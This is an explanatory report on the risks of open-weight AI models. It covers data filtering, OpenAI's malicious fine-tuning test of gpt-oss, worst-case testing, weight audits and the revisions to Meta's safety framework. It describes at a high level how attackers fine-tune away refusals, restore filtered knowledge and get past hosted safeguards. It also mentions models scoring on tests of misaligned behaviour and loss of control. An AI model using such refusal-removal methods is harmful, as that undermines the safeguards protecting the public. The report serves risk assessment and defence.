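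Another possible reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. The filter applied only to later stages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The score may also understate the effect. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and a harder test might have shown a wider gap. But an attacker can make more than three attempts, and can fine-tune the model on exploits that security researchers have published.

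By Moonshot's own standard, the cuts made a difference, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released one did not. But this comparison concerns marginal risk and is little evidence of whether the model is safe. A model that solves four-fifths of such tasks would considerably help a criminal if DeepSeek's did not already exist.

### What defenders lose

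Filtering the training data withholds knowledge from every user, whatever their purpose. Papers that explain how a virus spreads also help people design vaccines, so a model trained without them is less useful to vaccine designers as well as to attackers. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one document in twelve, although much less of the text was hazardous. Better classifiers or token-level filtering would remove less harmless text, but no classifier can separate the harmful and beneficial uses of the same knowledge.

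The problem is worst in computer security, where finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Hugging Face, which used an open model against an attacker after a commercial one refused to help, would have gained less from a model with weaker hacking skills. Attackers can justify the expense of restoring those skills more easily than a small organisation that wants to check its own code can.

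Developers can limit this loss by giving only vetted users access to the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter its training data and let vetted users connect the model to a database of the removed material, since filtered models make good use of information in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can delete that part before publishing the model and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted users.

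## Testing a model as an attacker could modify it

The developer of a hosted model can argue that its safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do. A developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on that argument, because attackers can remove refusals cheaply and can often restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. The developer has to show that the model's risks would be acceptable without its safeguards and after any further training an attacker might do.

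Ordinary safety tests examine a model as released, so they cannot show what it could do after an attacker modifies it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored about 0% on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the human experts, who got roughly 20%. Tse and colleagues write that standard question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that developers must consider the full range of modified versions others might make.

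### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in two sizes, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights. Its researchers call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

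This is a generous budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the final training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. If an hour costs $2 to rent, that comes to $4.2 million, about what the imagined attacker could spend on computing. OpenAI's earlier experiments, data and staff would have cost a good deal more. Most published attacks on refusal training cost tens or hundreds of dollars.

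The team tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the High threshold there and they did not expect a little extra training to change that.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version further in biology, where it practised using a web browser and worked through specialist data, and another in hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept both versions private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping real attackers.

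In biology, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below High. For the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model with clever prompts. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

### Results in biology

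The four main biology tests compared the fine-tuned model with human experts as well as with other models.

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
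| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (a stricter baseline) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and in the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, o3 was ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

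The model was good at answering written questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need both skills, and troubleshooting is harder to learn from a book.

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a group more dangerous in biology. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss generally did better. During the test, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that its release would add little. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models or, in its own tests, given them a browser, so it probably understated what they could do. This does not weaken the conclusion, because it would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

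### Results in hacking

OpenAI counted a professional-level capture-the-flag challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. OpenAI also tested whether models could attack five simulated networks from start to finish, and every model scored zero without hints.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser hardly helped either, since the fine-tuned model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from losing time on slow commands, giving up on promising approaches or guessing the answer, and had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on similar long tasks, and training on 264 more puzzles did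 not fix these problems.

An attacker can also simply try more often. OpenAI estimated the effect with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the share of challenges the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt helps. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance. If α is below 1, the model tends to fail in the same way again. With invented numbers, a model with p = 0.2 would solve 93% of challenges in 12 attempts if α were 1, but only 54% if α were 0.5.

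OpenAI fitted this curve to its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers might well make that many attempts, but defenders would probably notice an attacker on a live network long before that.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI sent a draft of its method to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

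An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated what the models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, because the original data was too unlike ProtocolQA, and introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It declined to use a stronger method of choosing among several attempts in every test because it expected little gain.

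METR (2025) published its own, more reserved account. METR made 17 of the recommendations, and its table lists eight as carried out, while OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

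To judge the method, METR initially had the draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that OpenAI had put through the same kind of training. METR reviewed the experiment's design but did not independently try to make gpt-oss more dangerous. The review also did not cover attackers richer than the one OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

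### From the scores to the High threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own senior staff, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it had, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would have required sufficient safeguards before release, and for an open-weight model those safeguards would have to withstand an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Because gpt-oss stayed below the threshold, OpenAI did not have to show that the model had such safeguards.

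Outsiders can check most of the evidence for this verdict but not the criteria OpenAI applied to it. METR asked for clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. A company can reasonably want to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but without the criteria outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss was far below the threshold or just below it.

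The margin may not have been large. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the verdict depended a good deal on that test. One recommendation was to exclude ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. Results on the new TroubleshootingBench led to the same verdict, which is some reassurance that it did not depend on the peculiarities of one set of questions.

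The tests also do not measure quite what the threshold describes. The biology threshold concerns help to novices, but OpenAI mostly compared the model's answers with those of experts. A model could do worse than an expert and still greatly help a novice, or it could write excellent answers that a novice could not carry out in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a more direct method, the human uplift trial, which follows the design of randomised medical trials. Some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helps. Such trials are slower and more expensive than a set of questions, and a developer would have to run one on the fine-tuned version to learn about the worst case.

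OpenAI had already treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and it wrote that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High. Open-weight models were then about three months behind the best hosted models in general ability. If the lag in biology was similar, openly available models probably reached ChatGPT Agent's level before the end of 2025.

### What a worst-case test can establish

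The quantity a developer wants to know is the most that any attacker could get out of the weights:

W(B, t) = max score(m(θ)), over all methods m known at date t with cost(m) ≤ B

Here θ is the published weights, m is a method of modifying or using them, m(θ) is the result, and score measures its dangerous ability. W is the highest score an attacker can reach with any method within budget B. A test tries only some of these methods and reports the best result, so apart from random error, that result cannot exceed W.

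Testing can show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that the model is safe. One successful modification is enough to show that the model can reach a threshold. If every attempt fails, the developer learns only what one team could do with its budget at the time, and how informative that is depends on the team's skill and effort.

OpenAI's team was strong and used the company's best training methods, which were probably better than anything an outside attacker had in August 2025. Its data was weaker. OpenAI says its training sets were fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. It also says it gave the model only basic tools. Other researchers have got better results in hacking by having one copy of a model plan and assign tasks to other copies.

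The team also did not try teaching the model more biology through further pre-training. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction. OpenAI suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the biology data, but it also lists the lack of further pre-training as one reason it may have underestimated the model. Halving some data also removes much less than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of restoring a thoroughly filtered subject.

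The amount of training also matters. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the data, training objective, schedule and number of updates, and examines why defences erode when training continues. A developer whose test ends after a fixed amount of training should at least check whether the score was still rising when training stopped.

### New methods for old weights

W also depends on the date, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. The clearest example is work from early 2025, cited by Casper and colleagues, showing that fine-tuning on only about 1,000 examples, combined with longer reasoning, can raise a model well above its advertised ability. Each example paired a problem with a long written solution, and after training on them, an ordinary model also reasoned at length before answering.

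Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before this method was available, so its testing at the time could not have included it. Half a year later, anyone with the weights and enough computing power could apply the method cheaply. Casper and colleagues call such hidden potential a "capability overhang" and write that it is poorly understood in open-weight models.

The example is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker had little reason to improve the big Llama model. By February 2025 people could already download DeepSeek-R1, which was newer, reasoned at length without any such treatment and was much cheaper to run. An overhang adds most when the old model is still among the best available, or is unusually strong in some dangerous field. But a new method also improves many downloaded models at once, including those that developers released based on earlier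 tests. Each may still look harmless compared with the others, even though all of them have become more capable.

A developer could leave a margin by publishing a model only if the fine-tuned version falls well short of the threshold. It is hard to say how wide that margin should be, because scores rise unevenly. The 1,000 examples raised the score in one step by as much as a developer extrapolating from past progress might have expected in a year. Developers could also judge a model by properties fixed at release, such as how much computation was used to train it and how well it predicts unseen text. These track the general ability that future methods will build on. But they do not distinguish a model that knows a lot about virology from one that knows a lot about law, so they would be a crude basis for a decision about biological weapons.

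Developers could also repeat the worst-case test after release, using methods that have appeared since. If the new results showed greater risk, they could not withdraw the model, but they could warn companies that screen DNA orders or maintain vulnerable software. They would also know more before releasing their next model.

### Audits with full access to the weights

Outsiders who can only query a model cannot find out what it would do after modification. Auditors with full access can fine-tune the model and inspect its internal states, which is why the UK AI Security Institute rated such audits highly. The institute calls worst-case tests of this kind a crucial step before an open-weight release.

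Full access also allows auditors to try modifications other than fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues list several:

- steering, which means changing the model's internal states while it runs;
- pruning, which deletes some of the weights;
- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory;
- merging, which combines the weights of several models;
- distillation, which trains another model to imitate this one.

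People routinely prune and quantize models to run them on cheaper machines, which can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's test concentrated on reinforcement learning, with short trials of a few other techniques. Casper and colleagues write that no existing test framework covers the full range of modifications, and that trying every combination would take too much computing.

Research on biological models shows that auditors can learn about misuse risk by examining a model's internal states. BioRiskEval, developed by a team from Scale, Princeton and other institutions, is a set of tests for models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes it as a realistic simulation of an attack on models whose developers had filtered the training data. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations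 on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases, while in others training was hardly necessary. The researchers used linear probing, which fits a very simple formula to a model's internal states, and found that these states could already contain signals relevant to misuse.

This kind of audit is easy to arrange after release, since anyone can download the weights, but by then it can only inform later decisions. Before release, the auditor needs a copy of the weights or access to the developer's machines. That creates some risk of theft, and the developer will want to keep the weights private if the audit finds serious problems. The auditor also needs time, and two or three weeks is short for collecting specialist data and running several rounds of training.

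### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

By March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. Meta's framework also has a testing rule for open releases. The other tests published in 2026 cover only parts of the worst case.

The most substantial assessment came from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model as Moonshot offered it from 16 July, before it published the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for leading American models, according to Forkast. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, the fine-tuned gpt-oss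 had not completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but those networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

Removing refusals would probably have changed these figures little, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. Training it further in hacking might have raised them, so they are best read as a minimum. The agencies could run only a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. TechInformed reports that their overall estimate of K3's ability rested on a single benchmark and was therefore less certain than those for the American models. The agencies tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which makes the comparison of ability fair. The public still faces those safeguards when using the hosted American models, but anyone who downloads K3 can use all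 of its measured ability.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Counting those refusals as failures would have understated the hosted model's ability. METR had asked OpenAI to separate refusals from failures of ability for this reason.

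The Combating Terrorism Center article presents all its figures, including those for models without guardrails, as lower bounds because the testers asked each question only once and did not retry after a refusal. The test also measured willingness to answer, so it shows the effect of removing refusals but not how much capability an attacker could add.

Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the data cuts comes closer to a worst-case estimate for hacking. An attacker who restored everything the cuts had removed might get roughly the uncut version's score, and one who trained the model specifically for hacking might do better. The comparison does not show how much data or computing either attacker would need.

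## Meta's safety framework and its open releases

Meta rewrote its safety framework in April 2026 and committed to a worst-case fine-tuning test for open-weight models. That month it also launched Muse Spark, a hosted model that it would not have released without safeguards, and kept the weights private. Six months later it published the weights of a newer version.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

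Meta (2025) published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. Both start from catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta breaks each outcome down into threat scenarios, which describe how someone might bring it about with a model's help, and rates each model by how much it would help.

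| Clause | February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: the model's ability | Would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario while still in development, or could "uniquely enable" one once deployed, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate |
| Critical: Meta's response | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
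| High: the model's ability | Gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | Could "substantially contribute" to a scenario once deployed |
| High: Meta's response | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Who may use a High model's weights | A core research team | People cleared under "heightened access controls" |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
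| Subjects covered | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI systems |

The rule for High models changed less than the new labels suggest. In 2025 Meta's stated measure for a High model was to reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could presumably release the model. Version 2 requires the same reduction and adds that Meta must define, implement and validate the mitigations first. The main change is that Meta can now plan to release a High model and look for mitigations that would justify it, whereas in 2025 it kept such a model within a small team and wrote that it would not release it externally.

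The rule for Critical models changed more. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers that could prevent the catastrophe. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations. The table in version 2 allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A later passage is stricter and requires working safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also rewrote the introduction's sentence on Critical models whose risk it cannot mitigate, removing the words "stop development and".

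### Which models count as dangerous

Under the 2025 definition, a model uniquely enabled a threat scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that model. This standard is hard to meet when rival models have similar capabilities. Under version 2, a model only has to be "a material factor" in the outcome to contribute substantially.

Meta's change log presents this as the new main standard for both High and Critical. But the 2025 standard for High was already "significant uplift", which is close to being a material factor. The lower bar therefore matters most for Critical, which a model in development can now reach without being the only one able to help.

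Meta also widened some of the threat scenarios. In 2025 the main hacking scenario was a fully automated break-in at a large company that followed the best security practices. Version 2 covers targets whose security is typical of their kind. For newly discovered software flaws, Meta dropped the condition that an attacker must exploit them before defenders can find and patch them.

Both versions cover only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people cannot already bring about with existing tools and resources, but Version 2 also excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison. This makes the baseline fixed, so a rival's open release should not remove an outcome from the framework. However, Version 2 still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, a baseline that changes with each new release.

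Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted the day after version 2's date, calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The description fits how Meta rates models and what it promises to report. It is harder to defend for the responses, since Meta removed both plain prohibitions from its table.

### Which mitigations survive an open release

Most of the mitigations that Meta lists in either version depend on hosting the model.

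| Mitigation | Version | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, listed in 2025 simply as fine-tuning | Both | Present in every copy, but anyone can try to train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Both | Work on Meta's own service, and on others only if the host installs them |
| Protocols for responding to misuse | 2025 | Meta can investigate and warn people, but cannot correct the copies |
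| Sanctions screening and blocking by location | 2025 | At most a check at the first download |
| Rate limits, identity controls, logging and abuse monitoring | Version 2 | Work on Meta's own service only |
| Staged release, or early access for defenders | Both | Defenders keep whatever they fixed during the head start |
| Fewer restrictions for trusted researchers | Version 2 | No longer a way to separate trusted from untrusted users |
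| Security tools and tests for defenders | Version 2 | Remain available whatever happens to the model |
| Protection of the weights against theft | Both | Ends on release |

Safety training is the only listed measure that still limits what a downloaded copy will do. The head start for defenders and the security tools also remain possible with an open release, but they help against hacking and do little against a biological weapon. Neither list includes filtering the training data, which has held up better against fine-tuning than safety training has. The lists only give examples, so Meta could still use it.

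Version 2 also covers loss of control, when people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Meta considers this about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. Its planned mitigations rely largely on systems that detect worrying behaviour and on keeping models easy to monitor. For a downloaded copy, someone other than Meta would have to run the detection systems.

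### Version 2's rules for open weights

Several clauses of version 2 set stricter requirements for open releases, and the most important one concerns testing. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, Meta will train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss. Version 2 does not specify how much computing or data Meta must use, so the strength of the test depends on the people who run it.

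Under a second clause, Meta assumes when it tests a hosted model's mitigations that attackers can send requests and use the best known methods of getting round refusals. For open weights, it also assumes that attackers can change the model's behaviour "through continued training", so a refusal rate measured on the unmodified model is not enough.

The rules for hacking show how a rating can depend on the planned release. Meta first gives the model simple capture-the-flag puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it High for that type of deployment and does not deploy it that way until it has tested the model on harder tasks. Meta then rates the model High if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alerts, or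 produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. For an open release, Meta also runs these tests after fine-tuning, so Meta could rate the same model moderate if it runs on Meta's servers and High if people can download it.

By these standards, a fine-tuned open-weight model may well already be High. GLM-5.3 reportedly turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. However, exploiting a flaw with a published fix is easier than finding a new one, and Meta would have to judge whether such a flaw is critical.

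Meta can consider an attacker's costs, including computing, restricted materials and laboratory space. This is reasonable for a weapon that needs rare equipment. It is less reassuring when applied to removing a model's safeguards, because one group can pay to do that and share the result.

Version 2 also requires Meta to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, covering its tests, mitigations and reasons for deployment. Meta must update the report promptly if the risk changes materially, for example when a closed model moves to open release. The report must appear "in a timely manner" in connection with the release, which could mean after it. A late report is less useful for an open-weight model because Meta cannot withdraw the model if critics find a mistake.

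### The criterion for biological weapons questions

Version 2 gives one numerical example of sufficient mitigations in biology, based on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta would accept a rate of refusals or safe answers of at least 80% for ordinary requests and 40% "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. It may raise these thresholds where the model's abilities or deployment create more risk.

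The second figure is ambiguous. It could mean that 40% of requests must stay safe against all attacks combined, or that each attack taken separately must leave 40% of answers safe. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 60% of requests, independently of one another. Someone who tries all three gets a harmful answer to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of requests, yet the model meets the criterion on the second reading. The figure would be lower for real attacks, which tend to succeed on the same requests.

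Either reading is fairly permissive even for a hosted model, though it makes some sense there because Meta can also see repeated attempts and ban the account. On a downloaded copy, someone can keep trying until an attack works.

The clause about continued training implies that the typical set of attacks includes fine-tuning, which would make the criterion much stricter for open weights. Fine-tuning left all 21 models in the TamperBench study willing to give detailed harmful answers, so a model with ordinary safety training would probably fall far below 40%. The same model might pass if the set contained only clever prompts. Meta promises to list and justify the attacks in each preparedness report, so outsiders could check whether fine-tuning is among them.

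Meta's example limits for loss of control are also fairly permissive. A model that has reached certain abilities should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on the misalignment test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

### A High model proposed for open release

If Meta rates a model High for biology before mitigation and wants to publish its weights, version 2 of its framework requires it to reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower and show that the reduction holds for an open release.

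Meta could not count filters, rate limits, identity checks or monitoring as safeguards for an openly released model. Refusal training would count only if it held up against an attacker who trained the model further, and no published method has been shown to do that on a model as large as the leading ones. Giving defenders early access might help with a hacking risk, since software makers could fix flaws before the release. For a biological risk, the companies that screen DNA orders would need to improve their screening permanently, and a few weeks' notice would not be enough for that.

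Meta could instead make the model less capable by training a new version on data without the dangerous material or by publishing a smaller model. Either option could lower the rating before mitigation, in which case Meta would no longer need safeguards that survive tampering. Meta would have to repeat the fine-tuning test on the new version, because an attacker could try to teach it the missing material.

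Meta could also argue that the remaining barriers are high enough, since Version 2 of its framework lets it consider whether an attacker could get the materials, laboratory and computers. But Meta presumably already considered these barriers when it judged the model to be High risk, so treating them as mitigations would count them twice.

If none of this works, Meta cannot publish the weights under its own rule, because Version 2 counts open release as deployment and allows deployment of a High model only with sufficient mitigations. But Version 2 does not explicitly require Meta to withhold the weights. The 2025 label "Do not release" came closer, but it applied to every kind of external release. Meta could easily write an explicit rule, such as a promise to keep the weights of any High model private unless its safeguards survive a stated amount of fine-tuning. Without one, the decision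 depends on whether Meta's own officers consider the mitigations sufficient.

The same model could be rated Critical for open release and High for hosted use if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta could control that risk on its servers but not in downloaded copies. Version 2 ties this part of the Critical rating to "the proposed deployment context", so Meta could avoid the rating by dropping its plan to release the weights.

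### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta faced a similar decision with Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, the model without mitigations met the High threshold for chemical and biological risks. Meta had not shown that the model would help an attacker, but its tests could not rule this out. Meta rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in the Cybench hacking test on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

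To reduce chemical and biological risks, Meta added refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour. It then rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and released Muse Spark in its assistant, Meta AI. The last two mitigations require a provider that can see the traffic.

The refusal scores also depended on hosting. Muse Spark gave safe responses to 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, well above the 80% in Meta's example and GPT-5.4's 75.4%. But Meta measured this on the deployed system, so the figure does not show how the weights would behave without the surrounding software. Attackers who adapted over several turns still got past the model's general content rules 44.6% of the time. Outside human testers found a few attacks that worked, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before the launch, which it could not have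 done for copies on other people's computers.

Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the obstacles that would normally stop someone from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats and 50.0% on biological threats, while the strongest open model scored 53.3% and 56.3%. Both scored 92% on the practical side of an attack. Releasing Muse Spark openly might therefore have added little to the biological risk from existing open models, but rather more to the chemical risk.

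Meta kept the weights private, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that the company cited safety concerns. In May Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, called the model "not suitable for open sourcing", shortly after first speaking publicly about it on Core Memory's podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. His remark mattered more than another executive's would, because under version 2 of the framework the Chief AI Officer helps assign a model's rating and approves its deployment.

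Meta also widened access by adding a version in which several copies of the model work on one problem. This version kept the same ratings, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta let outside developers build on the model through a programming interface, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Developers could connect the model to their own tools, but their requests still went through Meta's servers.

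### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights that was distilled from Muse Spark and runs on a single graphics card. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented openness as a matter of principle, calling a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta may also have had a commercial motive, to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

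The framework did not require a safety assessment of Muse Glimmer. Version 2 applies to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It also applies to models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous subject than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has found dangerous without mitigation. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Muse Glimmer does not meet these criteria because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark.

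Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three subjects. Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark, a stronger model with the same rating, but reran the tests for chemistry and biology. The table compares the model's scores, as percentages, with those of Muse Spark and Kimi K3. All six tests cover scientific knowledge or laboratory troubleshooting.

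| Test | Muse Spark, hosted | Kimi K3, open weights | Muse Glimmer, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| HPCT | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| VCT | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 |

Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on every test, and Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. This marginal-risk argument is strong because anyone who wanted help with biology could already download a better model. It uses a different baseline from the "net new" rule in version 2 of Meta's framework, which compares a model with what people can do without general-purpose AI.

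The card does not mention training Muse Glimmer further in biology before testing it, a step version 2 requires for frontier models that Meta might publish. This is less worrying because an attacker with the skill to improve Muse Glimmer could usually do better by starting from the larger Kimi K3, unless the cost of running it was the main obstacle.

The safeguards in the model card are safety training and a recommendation that people who build products with the model add their own guardrails. The card also rules out any use prohibited by the model's licence, but that licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict what people use a model for.

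The same table shows that by August, Kimi K3, whose weights were public, was ahead of the April version of Muse Spark on three of the tests and behind on three. If Meta had kept Muse Spark closed because its weights would give attackers new help in biology, that reason was much weaker by then. But Muse Spark without mitigations was still as capable as in April, so its rating should have stayed High under a baseline without general-purpose AI.

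### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it promised to publish a version of Muse Spark, and it did so on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that the published model, Muse Spark Open, is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as built for coding and long agentic tasks. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it among American open-weight models.

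Meta did not publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark 1.3, which it was already hosting. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would open those weights. Publishing an older version while hosting a newer one is a rough form of staged release. It gives the developer time to see how people misuse the hosted model, and it keeps the open model behind the strongest one. Meta did not commit to a fixed delay, and in October the delay was a matter of months.

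Access to the weights is loosely controlled. According to Mixpeek, a company that sells tools for searching media, Hugging Face users must pass a gate to download Muse Spark Open. The Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence is more permissive. Neither a gate nor a licence controls copies that users pass on.

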